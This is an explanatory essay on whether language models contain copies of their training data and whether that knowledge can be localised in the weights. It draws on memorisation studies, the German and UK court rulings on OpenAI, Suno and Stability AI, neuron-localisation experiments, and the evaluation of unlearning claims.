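Neither a six-token prompt nor the roughly 100 lines of ordinary software that ran the experiment can contain a novel. Cooper and colleagues quote a general argument about such cases from *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), by Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann. The paper argues that if someone can extract memorised content from a model, that content must be encoded in the model's parameters, because "There is nowhere else it could be."

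This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on ruling out other explanations: the model might have found the text on the web, the prompt might have supplied it, or the match might be a coincidence. None of these is plausible in the *Harry Potter* experiment, so the weights must retain the text, and the accuracy of the output shows that they contain a copy.

It establishes only that the text is "in the parameters", which could mean in a few thousand of them or in all of them. The model might read the text out or build it up from pieces that it also uses for other books. Cooper and Grimmelmann don't need to settle either question, because their conclusion is about what the model as a whole contains.

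### How much text fits in the weights

A model can contain a book, but estimates of capacity show that it can't contain all its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (called weights here). Part of the training used random data. One random string doesn't help predict another, so a model that predicts such data better than chance must have memorised some of it. The amount memorised grew with the dataset until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

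The figure for facts is lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on inferring a model's size from what it knows, cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that used invented facts and found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The 2026 paper treats 3.6 as a refinement of that estimate, but the two numbers measure different things. Results differ even among tests on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues using random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. A model's capacity evidently depends on what it has to learn and how it is trained, so any single figure is a rough guide.

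For a model with 8 billion parameters, the highest of these estimates gives

$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6\ \text{bits}=28.8\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}=3.6\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

At 2 bits per parameter, the model's capacity would be 2 gigabytes. The training text for a recent model can run to ten trillion tokens, or about 40 terabytes if a token averages four characters, which is roughly 11,000 times as much as 3.6 gigabytes. Even if perfect compression reduced the text to a tenth of its size, it would still be about 1,100 times too large, so a model of this size can't contain a copy of everything it was trained on.

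A model doesn't have the capacity to store a copy of all its training data, but it has plenty of room for a copy of any particular work. A novel of half a million characters takes up half a megabyte uncompressed. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is far larger than any that Morris and colleagues tested, its capacity is 31.5 gigabytes, or about 63,000 such novels.

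These calculations count bits in the model as a whole. The totals would be the same whether each book had its own weights or was spread across all of them.

### Reciting with the help of ordinary English

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found evidence against the idea that models use separate weights for recitation and ordinary language. They inserted chosen passages into the training data of partly trained versions of Pythia and continued the training. The models memorised a passage verbatim only after it had appeared a fair number of times. Versions from later in training memorised more readily, even when the passages were unlike the rest of the training data. The states that triggered recitation were distributed and encoded high-level features of the text, and the model's general language ability played an important part in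 producing the words.

Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorisation probably doesn't come from specific weights or mechanisms. The later study of books is consistent with part of this. It found that newer Llama models generally memorised more of a given book than older ones of about the same size, as one would expect if better models memorise more easily. But Meta changed many things between versions, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference.

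A model can contain a copy of a text and still depend on general knowledge to produce it. The numbers in this example are invented but reasonable. Specifying a 50-token passage from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes about 850 bits if all tokens are equally likely. Suppose a model that has never seen the passage gives each correct token an average probability of 0.25. It then lacks 2 bits per token, or 100 bits in all. After memorising the passage, it gives each correct token an average probability of 0.986 and lacks only about 1 bit in total. General knowledge of English has supplied about 750 of the 850 bits, and training on this passage another 99.

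We can recover every word of this passage from the model, so the model contains a copy of it. But the model produces the passage mostly with structure it uses for English in general, so the process is also partly reconstruction. Bartlett's experiments contrasted copying with reconstruction because his students' versions kept changing. In a language model, learned structure and a small amount of specific information can together reproduce the original exactly.

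This also makes a location harder to find, because damaging the weights that handle grammar would ruin the recitation along with much else. The 99 bits specific to the passage might still have their own location, though Huang and colleagues' results make that less likely.

### Munich: lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" without letting it search the web, and received recognisable lyrics with some changes.

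OpenAI denied that these answers revealed copies in the model. It argued that the parameters reflect relationships between tokens learned from the whole training set, and that the model isn't a database that finds and returns training data. It said that every earlier technology for reproducing works had an identifiable set of data that embodied the work, but that the model had no such data for the lyrics. It also argued that the probabilities of particular word sequences don't exist in the model until someone enters a prompt.

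That last point is true of activations, but even before anyone asks for the lyrics, the weights dispose the model to produce them.

OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how prompts can do this, it wrote a riddle in 13 parts. One answer was 36, the product of six and six. Another was "Neuer", the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup and the German word for "new". Together, the answers formed lines from the choruses of two of the songs. The riddle is a good example of text that comes from the prompt rather than the weights, since its author had to know the lyrics to write it. But the court pointed out that the riddle has little in common with a question that gives only a title.

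The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG, München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or through a device. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly" contained in the models, and that they were too long and complex for the models' answers to match them by coincidence.

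The judges only needed to know that the lyrics could be recovered. They didn't require GEMA to identify a separate set of data for each song, and they left open how memorisation works in detail. They also considered it irrelevant whether one speaks of storing, copying or, as OpenAI did, parameters that reflect what the model has learned.

This is storage in the sense of a copy, but the court accepted recognisable lyrics, a looser standard than the 50 exact tokens that Cooper and colleagues required in their study of books. The judges also wrote that training had transferred the lyrics completely into the parameters. ChatGPT's altered answers don't show a complete transfer, although the parts it got right are good evidence that it had retained at least those parts.

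Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critical commentary on the judgment, objects that the evidence showed only what ChatGPT can output, and that the court assumed what the parameters contain. But the court could reasonably infer from the outputs that the parameters contain the lyrics, because other explanations are implausible. GEMA's questions didn't contain the lyrics, and ChatGPT wasn't searching the web. The objection would be stronger if the court had claimed to know how or where the parameters encode the songs.

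OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says the court misunderstood how models work, and that they don't store copies of training data that someone can simply call up. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### London: photographs and Stable Diffusion

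On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion generates images from descriptions. Stability didn't deny that it had copied Getty's pictures during training. But Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any of the copying had taken place in the United Kingdom, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. Getty also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, giving as its reason that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question.

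Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, she reasoned that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that the model never had.

Getty argued that the model could count as an infringing copy because making it involved copying, not that the weights stored copies of its photographs. The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether anyone could recover particular works from the weights, which was the central dispute in Munich. For that reason the ruling doesn't contradict the Munich one as directly as it seems to, although PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* describes the courts as giving two readings of the same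 technical question.

Both courts took "storage" to mean containing a copy, but only the Munich court had to settle a dispute over whether the model contained one. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence about what image generators contain, and even weaker evidence about language models. Stable Diffusion might have memorised some pictures and not others, just as Llama 3.1 70B memorised *1984* but not *Sandman Slim*.

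On 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The court's decision can't settle every question about AI and copyright in the UK, as Pinsent Masons explains in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Munich again: Suno and the comparison with compression

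GEMA's second case was against Suno, a service that generates music. It concerned the music, not the lyrics, of six pieces, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Latino Pop", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The judges recognised the original music in the recordings Suno produced.

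Suno's position resembled OpenAI's. According to the court's press release, which DATEV published as *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, the company said that its weights represent learned patterns and general features, and that the model neither contains nor stores the training data. It said that any similarities arose from these patterns and because GEMA's prompts narrowed the possible outputs.

On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) again ruled largely for GEMA. Suno had argued that its parameters don't have enough capacity to store the training data exactly or almost exactly. The court called this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored all of it. The capacity estimates support the court, since a model thousands of times too small to store its training data can still have room for six songs.

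As in the OpenAI case, the court compared the model to two kinds of compressed file to explain how it can contain a work that nobody can find in it. An MP3 file discards sounds that people can hardly hear but still counts as a reproduction of the song. A progressive JPEG scatters the information about a picture through the file, so a blurred version of the whole picture appears first and sharpens as more of the file loads. On this view, a copy can be imperfect and spread out.

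The comparison works well for copying but less well for location. The parts of a JPEG may be scattered, but they all belong to one picture, and deleting the file removes only that picture. In a neural network, the same weight can contribute to many works, as every weight in the four-weight memory contributed to both Paris and Rome. An MP3 player can also play a song without being given its lyrics first. A compressed file loses detail according to fixed rules, whereas a model can fill a gap with something plausible, as ChatGPT did with the lyrics and Bartlett's students did when they added an island to the story.

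Suno also objected to how GEMA had obtained its evidence. GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", though only four times for "Mambo No. 5". The court answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the input and the probabilities stay the same.

That is correct, but repetition makes coincidences easier to find. Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts give 352 recordings, and GEMA said it had submitted the one that showed the infringement most strikingly. A coincidence with a 1% chance of occurring in each recording would appear at least once in 352 recordings about 97% of the time. A close match to a long melody is presumably far less likely than that, and Suno didn't suggest chance as the explanation, so the court's conclusion is still reasonable. It would have been more secure if, as a control,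 GEMA had entered the lyrics of songs released after the training just as many times and measured how close the best recordings came to their melodies.

The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* questions the court's description of these prompts as "simple and open-ended", since the complete lyrics made it clear which song GEMA wanted. This is a fair point about how people normally use the service, but it is weaker against the claim that the music was in the model, because the lyrics identified the song without containing its melody.

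The number of prompts did count against GEMA on another claim. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court refused to find that Suno had made the works available to the public in the strict legal sense, because users can't obtain a song when they choose if it may take 176 attempts. The court thus separated whether the music was in the model from how easily users could get it out, a distinction neuroscientists also make with silent engrams.

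In one passage, the judges claimed more than the evidence supported. Suno had argued that a reproduction requires a stable, addressable storage state that gives the same result independently of context. The court replied that the model has such a state and that anyone with full access to the parameters can reach it repeatedly and independently of context. Full access does make the output repeatable, because the user can turn off the random choices the model makes when generating. But nobody had shown how to find one of the songs in the parameters and read it out without a prompt. The court didn't need to claim that the model has such a state, since it held in the same paragraph that repeatable playback isn't a legal requirement.

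Elsewhere in the judgment, the judges were more careful. They weren't assuming that the model works like a database, so they refused to appoint an expert on that question. They also didn't assume that its outputs were exact copies of training data. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

### A copy without a known location

The rulings differ less about how models work than their results suggest:

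| Case | What the court had to decide | Sense of storage |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Whether the lyrics were recoverable from the model in recognisable form | Copy, with no location required |
| Getty v Stability AI | Whether a model can be an infringing copy if it contains no copy | Copy, whose absence Getty didn't dispute |
| GEMA v Suno | Whether the music was recoverable from the model in recognisable form | Copy, with one unnecessary claim close to lookup |

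OpenAI may well be right that its model isn't a database and that no one can point to the data that embody a song. But those claims are about lookup and location, and they don't show that the model contains no copy. The company's statement that models don't store copies that someone can simply call up combines the claim that there are no copies with the claim that no one can simply look them up, and the second could be true even if the first is false.

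The *Harry Potter* experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on legal definitions. Llama 3.1 70B produced the book from a few tokens, while models that had never trained on a book almost never reproduced its distinctive passages. This is strong evidence that the model retained the text and contains a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues obtained this evidence without examining which weights were responsible.

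Cooper and colleagues point out that courts have ordered the destruction of pirated DVDs and could do the same with models found to infringe copyright. If nobody knows where a model's copy of a book is, destroying the copy could mean destroying the whole model, including everything it learned from other sources. OpenAI told the Munich court that, in the current state of research, it isn't possible to make a model unlearn particular content.

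## Testing location claims on systems whose storage is known

Cooper and colleagues confirmed that Llama 3.1 70B contains the first *Harry Potter* book by comparing the model's output with the printed text. Checking where the book is in the weights is harder, because nobody has the right answer to compare a claim with. One way around this is to test the same search methods on systems that people already understand because they designed them or put the information there themselves.

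### The Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used, with small variations, in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from the simulation and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

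Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 (11%) stopped only one or two games. In an interview quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas said about 3% of the transistors affected only one game, which would be roughly 100 transistors. Each of these meets the necessity criterion for the game it affects and also seems to meet the specificity criterion.

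Yet none of these transistors holds any part of a game. The program for each game is in memory outside the processor, which fetches the instructions and carries them out. The transistors form general circuits, such as the ones that add two numbers, and Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". A transistor probably seems specific to Donkey Kong because the other two games don't need its circuit while they start up. A fourth game might need it too, so a comparison with only two other games is weak evidence that the transistor is specific to one.

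Recording the chip's activity was misleading in another way. Jonas and Kording measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the pixel most recently drawn. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with brightness, much like that of some neurons in the visual system. But the chip's design shows that the five transistors they present as examples have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They think the relationship probably arose because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

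SelfAwarePatterns objects that the removal experiment mixes up two levels. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, so a fair test would identify the transistors it needs for general operations, not for one particular program. Damage to a particular brain region, by contrast, often causes a particular loss. Jonas and Kording partly agree, writing that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation.

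Unlike the chip, a transformer holds what it has learned in the weights that researchers damage, not in external memory. But it also has general machinery, such as the MLP layers that contribute to answers about many landmarks. Someone who tests only a few facts could mistake part of this machinery for the place where one of those facts is stored.

### Hiding a sentence in chosen weights

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created known locations for new information inside language models. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models whose training data was older. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of MLP neurons across all layers and trained only the weights leading out of those neurons until the model could reproduce the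 sentence almost perfectly. They then tested whether five search methods could find those neurons.

The second test used text that models had memorised during their original training, including speeches by Churchill, the digits of pi and a journalist's email address. Nobody knows where such text is, so the team switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how many tokens of the text the model still predicted correctly. They also measured the effect on the other memorised texts. They preferred switching neurons off to editing weights because, as Hase and colleagues had found, an edit can succeed even in a badly chosen place.

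The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL. Each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in a layer, and in the first test the sentence was in 0.1% of them. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Search method | Share of the chosen neurons found | Drop for the target text | Drop for other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slimming | 69.5% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Hard Concrete | 68.0% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
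| Removing neurons one at a time | 31.9% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Largest activations | 30.6% | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.7% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Slimming and Hard Concrete both train a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while the model still produces the text. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons". All five methods did far better than chance, so they detect something real. The masks probably did best because they consider many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately.

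But the methods were not precise. In the first test they could select five times as many neurons as the team had trained, so even when a method found 69.5% of the trained neurons, about six out of seven of its selections were wrong. When Hard Concrete was limited to exactly as many neurons as the team had trained, it found 47.5% of them. Finding about half of the right neurons may be good enough for some purposes, but it doesn't justify calling the selected neurons "the place where the sentence is".

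Similar texts were damaged more than the average suggests. Switching off the neurons for one postal address made GPT-2 XL much worse at other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues can't tell whether the search was too crude to separate these texts or whether the model really uses the same neurons for all of them. The first test suggests that the crude search is at least part of the reason, since it selected many wrong neurons there too, and in that test the researchers knew which ones were right.

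The team also tested whether a memorised text is in a single layer. They used integrated gradients to select about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, either 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers or all from one layer, and removed them. Removing neurons across the layers lowered accuracy on the target text by 25.8 points. Removing them all from one layer did less damage, except in the lowest layer, where it also ruined accuracy on the other texts. Memorised text in this model therefore doesn't seem to be in any single layer.

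The model may not need every weight that the team trained, so these tests may unfairly penalize a method for leaving out an unnecessary one. Consistent with this, the methods found a larger share of the trained weights when the team trained fewer. The tests also train only a few weights on one sentence, whereas in ordinary training a fact appears in many documents while every weight is changing. Researchers can make the test more realistic by confining knowledge to chosen weights during training itself.

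### A transformer with a real lookup table

Some models contain a literal lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a module called Engram, which the researchers added to a transformer and scaled up to a model with 27 billion parameters. The module saves the model from recomputing fixed knowledge, such as what usually follows a familiar phrase. Although "engram" means a memory trace, the researchers did not design the module to test for such traces.

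Zhao (2026), in *Engram and LLM Memory*, explains the steps, which the module carries out for every token:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in trivial ways, such as capital letters.
2. It takes the last few tokens, for example "Eiffel Tower", and passes them through several hash functions. These are fixed formulas that turn a sequence of tokens into row numbers.
3. It fetches the rows with those numbers from a large table and joins them into one vector, $e$.
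4. It compares $e$ with the token's running vector, $h$, to decide how much of the retrieved information to let through, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Leaving out a small smoothing step, the calculation is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha\,W_V e,\qquad \alpha=\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

$W_V$ and $W_K$ are trained matrices, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. The gate, $\alpha$, lies between 0 (shut) and 1 (open) and is quite sensitive. If the vectors have 1,024 entries and we ignore any trained scaling, a cosine similarity of 0.1 opens the gate to 0.96, and a similarity of −0.1 closes it to 0.04. The gate matters because the row numbers depend only on the last few tokens, while $h$ also reflects the earlier text. The same words can therefore fetch the same rows in two documents,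 with the rows having an effect in only one.

This is literal lookup, with a cue, an address and an entry. Two phrases can share a row by accident, but with several hash functions they rarely share all their rows. But each entry is tied to a phrase rather than a fact. Ordinary training fills the table, so the rows for "Eiffel Tower" may contain "Paris", other information that helps predict what follows those words, or very little, and the rest of the model can also learn which city the tower is in.

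In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) therefore wrote known facts into such a table. DeepSeek had released the module's code but no trained weights, so Li trained four small models with up to 1.22 billion parameters. The facts were about individual users, such as the name of someone's cardiologist. The end of a prompt like "My favorite spice is" selects about 16 rows of the table, and Li adjusted only those rows until the model gave the right answer.

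Li could then observe the lookup. In tests with 16 facts, writing a fact raised the gate value at the end of the prompt from 0.02 to 0.99, while gates elsewhere stayed at about 0.04. The vectors at all other positions didn't change. Once the model continues writing, later tokens can attend to the changed position, so the effect can spread. Text that never uses those rows is unaffected. On unrelated text, the model's prediction error rose by 0.00005 bits per byte. When Li instead trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's existing matrices, on a user's facts, the error rose by 1.784 bits per byte, more than tripling.

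Retention, location and lookup all hold here for a fact in its stored wording. The fact is in a limited set of rows, which the program finds by address. Restoring the old rows removes the fact, and copying the new rows into another copy of the same model transfers it. Li's server does both whenever it switches users.

Whether a row contains a copy is less clear. Li's basic method trains the rows to produce only the first token of the answer, and it did badly on questions whose answers were long passages. Even that first token isn't obvious in what the rows add to the residual stream, which after training had a cosine similarity of only 0.16–0.18 with the token's direction in the model's output. The later layers evidently help produce the token, which also explains why the choice of layer matters. When Li wrote the same facts into a table in an early layer with the same amount of training,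 the model recalled only about a quarter of them instead of all.

Facts can interfere with one another even in a real table. When 100 facts about a user were written together, the right answer ranked first in 68% of cases. When the rows for each fact were trained separately, it ranked first at least 98% of the time, even with 1,000 facts. Li concludes that the table has enough room and that facts interfere when their rows are active together, much as overlapping keys did in the four-weight memory.

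The table's main weakness is that it matches words rather than meanings. A fact written for "My favorite spice is" doesn't help with "I love the spice", because the new wording leads to different rows. Li had to write the fact again for each expected wording, which raised accuracy on reworded prompts to 96.9%. The table also can't connect two facts. A model can use it to answer "who is my doctor" but not "where does my doctor work", unless someone has stored the second answer too. Li leaves such questions to a separate set of weights, trained once and shared by all users.

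Edited language models fail in similar ways. Li's results show that such failures don't rule out lookup, because a system that certainly uses lookup fails on the same kinds of questions.

### What a claim about location has to specify

When researchers call knowledge "localised", they can mean three things. *Representational localisation* means that someone can read the knowledge from a small set of units, for example with a probe. *Causal localisation* means that changing a small set of units changes the model's answers. *Editable localisation* means that updating a small region of the weights can change some of the model's answers without much effect on the rest.

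Evidence for one kind of localisation, whether decodable, causal or editable, isn't evidence for the others. Anyone could have estimated the latest pixel's brightness from the brightness-sensitive transistors, but those transistors didn't control it. Hase and colleagues found a similar gap between causal and editable localisation. The two coincide in Li's table only because the design makes the same rows responsible for both.

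A claim that others can check has to specify five things:

- the fact, and the set of questions that counts as a test of it
- which of the three kinds of localisation the evidence is for
- the units, such as layers, neurons or learned features, and the coordinates that describe them
- how large the selected part is, and what the researchers counted to measure it
- the procedure, including exactly what they changed and what they replaced it with

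Almost any search looks better if it can select more units. In Pythia 6.9B, Chang and colleagues lowered accuracy on the target text by 29.2 points when Hard Concrete selected 0.1% of neurons and by 57.7 points when it selected 0.5%. But the accuracy lost on other memorised texts nearly quadrupled, from 3.8 points to 14.7. Results can't be compared directly if the searches selected different numbers or kinds of units.

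The claim also needs controls. Researchers should repeat the same procedure, including any training, on random sites of the same size. In Chang's tests, switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But when Wang and Veitch used training to adapt the change to each site, random attention heads often did as well as the chosen ones. The more a procedure can adapt to a site, the weaker its success is as evidence about that site.

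The site should also matter for other wordings and tasks, or researchers should limit the claim to the wording they tested. Changing the site should leave other facts intact, especially closely related ones. Low average damage to those facts isn't enough, as the postal addresses showed, and the sample has to be much larger than three video games.

Removing part of a system tests whether it is necessary for a behavior, and transferring it elsewhere tests whether it is sufficient. A strong claim about location needs both tests. Removing a transistor can stop Donkey Kong from running, but adding that transistor to another machine won't make the machine run the game. With language models, researchers can try transfers between models or between prompts.

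Success in such a transfer can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a network contains three values, which are $(1,0,1)$ for "Paris" and $(-1,0,-1)$ for "Rome". The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The first value doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third.

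Now a researcher studies the direction $(1,1,0)$, which combines the first two values. Their sum is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, so the direction seems to represent the city. To transfer Paris along it, the researcher adds 1 to each of the first two values in the Rome run:

$$(-1,0,-1)+(1,1,0)=(0,1,-1),\qquad \text{output}=2\times1-1=1$$

The network now answers "Paris", although neither value the researcher changed contributes to its normal answer. Swapping only the first value would have had no effect, nor would swapping only the second, which is zero in both runs. The sign of a problem is that the second value is now 1, which never happens in normal use. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether each part of a direction matters separately and whether their intervention produces activations that also occur on ordinary text.

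### "This fact is in layer 17"

Suppose a team announces that the Eiffel Tower's city is in layer 17 of a model with 32 layers. The team replaced the output of that layer's MLP with its average value, and the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" fell from 90% to 12%. This is how the claim would fare line by line:

- *The fact and the questions.* One prompt tests one sentence. The team should write perhaps 40 questions, including other wordings, multiple choice and questions about the tower's country.
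- *The kind of localisation.* The experiment is evidence for causal localisation. It doesn't show that anyone can read "Paris" from layer 17, or that an edit would work better there than elsewhere.
- *The units.* "Layer 17" could mean the attention, the MLP or both. The team changed the MLP output at every token, although perhaps only the last token of the name matters.
- *The size.* One MLP out of 32 sounds small, but in a model with eight billion parameters it can contain more than 100 million weights. That is a very large place for one fact.
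- *The procedure.* Setting the output to zero, or replacing it with the output for a prompt about another landmark, might give a different result. The team should report more than one version.
- *Comparison sites.* If replacing the output of layer 15, 16 or 18 lowers the probability to about 20%, layer 17 isn't special.
- *Other wordings and tasks.* If the model fails the original sentence but still picks Paris from four options, the layer matters for one way of recalling the fact and may not matter for the others.
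- *Other facts.* The team should ask about several hundred other landmarks. If the model also forgets where the Louvre and the Space Needle are, layer 17 is more like the chip's adding circuit than like a store for the Eiffel Tower.
- *Removal and transfer.* So far the team has only removed something. It could insert layer 17's output for the tower into a prompt about the Colosseum and see whether the model answers "Paris".
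- *The normal route.* If that works, the team should check that the activations after the transfer resemble those in ordinary runs.

The claim would probably fail on other facts. The team could then look for something smaller, such as one direction in the layer's output. A claim that passed might read: "When we remove this direction at the last token of the name, the model gets 34 of our 40 questions about the tower's city wrong, and its accuracy on 500 other landmarks falls by one percentage point. No direction we found in any other layer affects more than 9 of the 40 questions." That would be good evidence for a causal location, but it would not show whether the model looks the city up there or works it out from features that the tower shares with other landmarks.

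## Claims that dangerous knowledge has been removed

A false claim that a model's knowledge of hazardous biology has been removed might lead a company to release a model it should have kept back, while a wrong claim about which layer stores the Eiffel Tower's city would harm nobody. The reasoning behind the two claims can look the same. Researchers identify the part of a model that supposedly stores the knowledge, change that part, and find that the model does no better than guessing on a test. They can conclude that the knowledge is gone if it was stored only in that part, but otherwise they know only that the model fails the test.

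### What developers claim and how they test it

Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe enough in a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. One kind rests on inability, the claim that a model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon even with its safeguards switched off. In 2025, leading developers were not claiming this about their newest models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. It also cites OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent, as a precaution, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both statements concern what the companies could establish by testing, not what the weights contain.

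Unlearning seems to allow a stronger claim than refusal training does, namely that the dangerous knowledge has been removed. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes several methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make hazardous text less likely. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the activations in some layers when the model processes hazardous text and is designed to preserve them for other text. That claim would be especially valuable for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can train such a model further so that it stops refusing.

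Researchers often evaluate unlearning with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. It covers biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, so it measures a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A method looks successful if the model's score falls to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, while its scores on general tests hardly change.

But a model can beat random guessing on the test without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives 46%, so a model that is good at guessing should score well above the 25% expected by chance. A fall to 25% may mean that unlearning has disrupted how the model handles such questions, rather than that the model lacks the answers.

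O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Even on this better test, a score at chance leaves room for some knowledge. Guessing on 868 questions gives 25%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. A model that knows 3% of the answers and guesses the rest should score

$$0.03+0.97\times0.25\approx27\%,$$

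which is within that margin. Such a model would know the answers to about 26 of the questions.

### Three explanations for one score

Take a harmless fact instead: the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948. Suppose that after unlearning, a model picks the right year from four options no more often than chance. The fact may be *erased*, so that nothing in the weights favours 1948 over 1949. It may be *present but not expressed*, like the silent engrams in mice, because unlearning has blocked its effect on the model's answers. Or the model may *express it by another route*, failing at multiple choice but giving the right year in a short history of the WHO. These explanations make different predictions:

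| Test | Erased | Present but not expressed | Expressed by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | Chance | Chance, or a few right answers | Right for some wordings or formats |
| A related inference, such as whether the WHO is older than NATO (1949) | No better than a model that never saw the date | Mostly the same | Often right |
| The question in French | Chance | Chance, or a few right answers | Possibly right |
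| Speed of relearning | Same as a model that never saw the date | Usually faster | Faster |

If a model still reliably answers a question correctly in French after unlearning, the knowledge has not been erased. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which unlearned models produced information when someone rephrased or translated the question. A failure to answer is harder to interpret, because nobody can try every wording. A failure to draw inferences from a fact is especially weak evidence of erasure, since edited models often can't reason with a new fact that they can state.

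If a model fails the first three tests, the fact may be erased or merely unexpressed. The speed of relearning may distinguish the two.

### Ebbinghaus's savings

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a way of measuring memory by relearning in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned the same lists again. If the first learning took time $L$ and relearning after a delay $t$ took time $L_t$, the savings were

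$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L}.$$

*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, a savings of 20%. Dros spent 70 hours repeating the original experiment on himself, with delays of up to 31 days, and got results similar to Ebbinghaus's. Ebbinghaus's own savings after 24 hours were about 34%, according to *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022).

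A person who can't recite any of a list may still relearn it faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes the same effect in animals. A conditioned response disappears when the signal repeatedly comes alone, but the animal later reacquires it faster than it first learned it. Savings are evidence of retention in its weakest sense, but they don't show where the trace is or whether anything looks it up.

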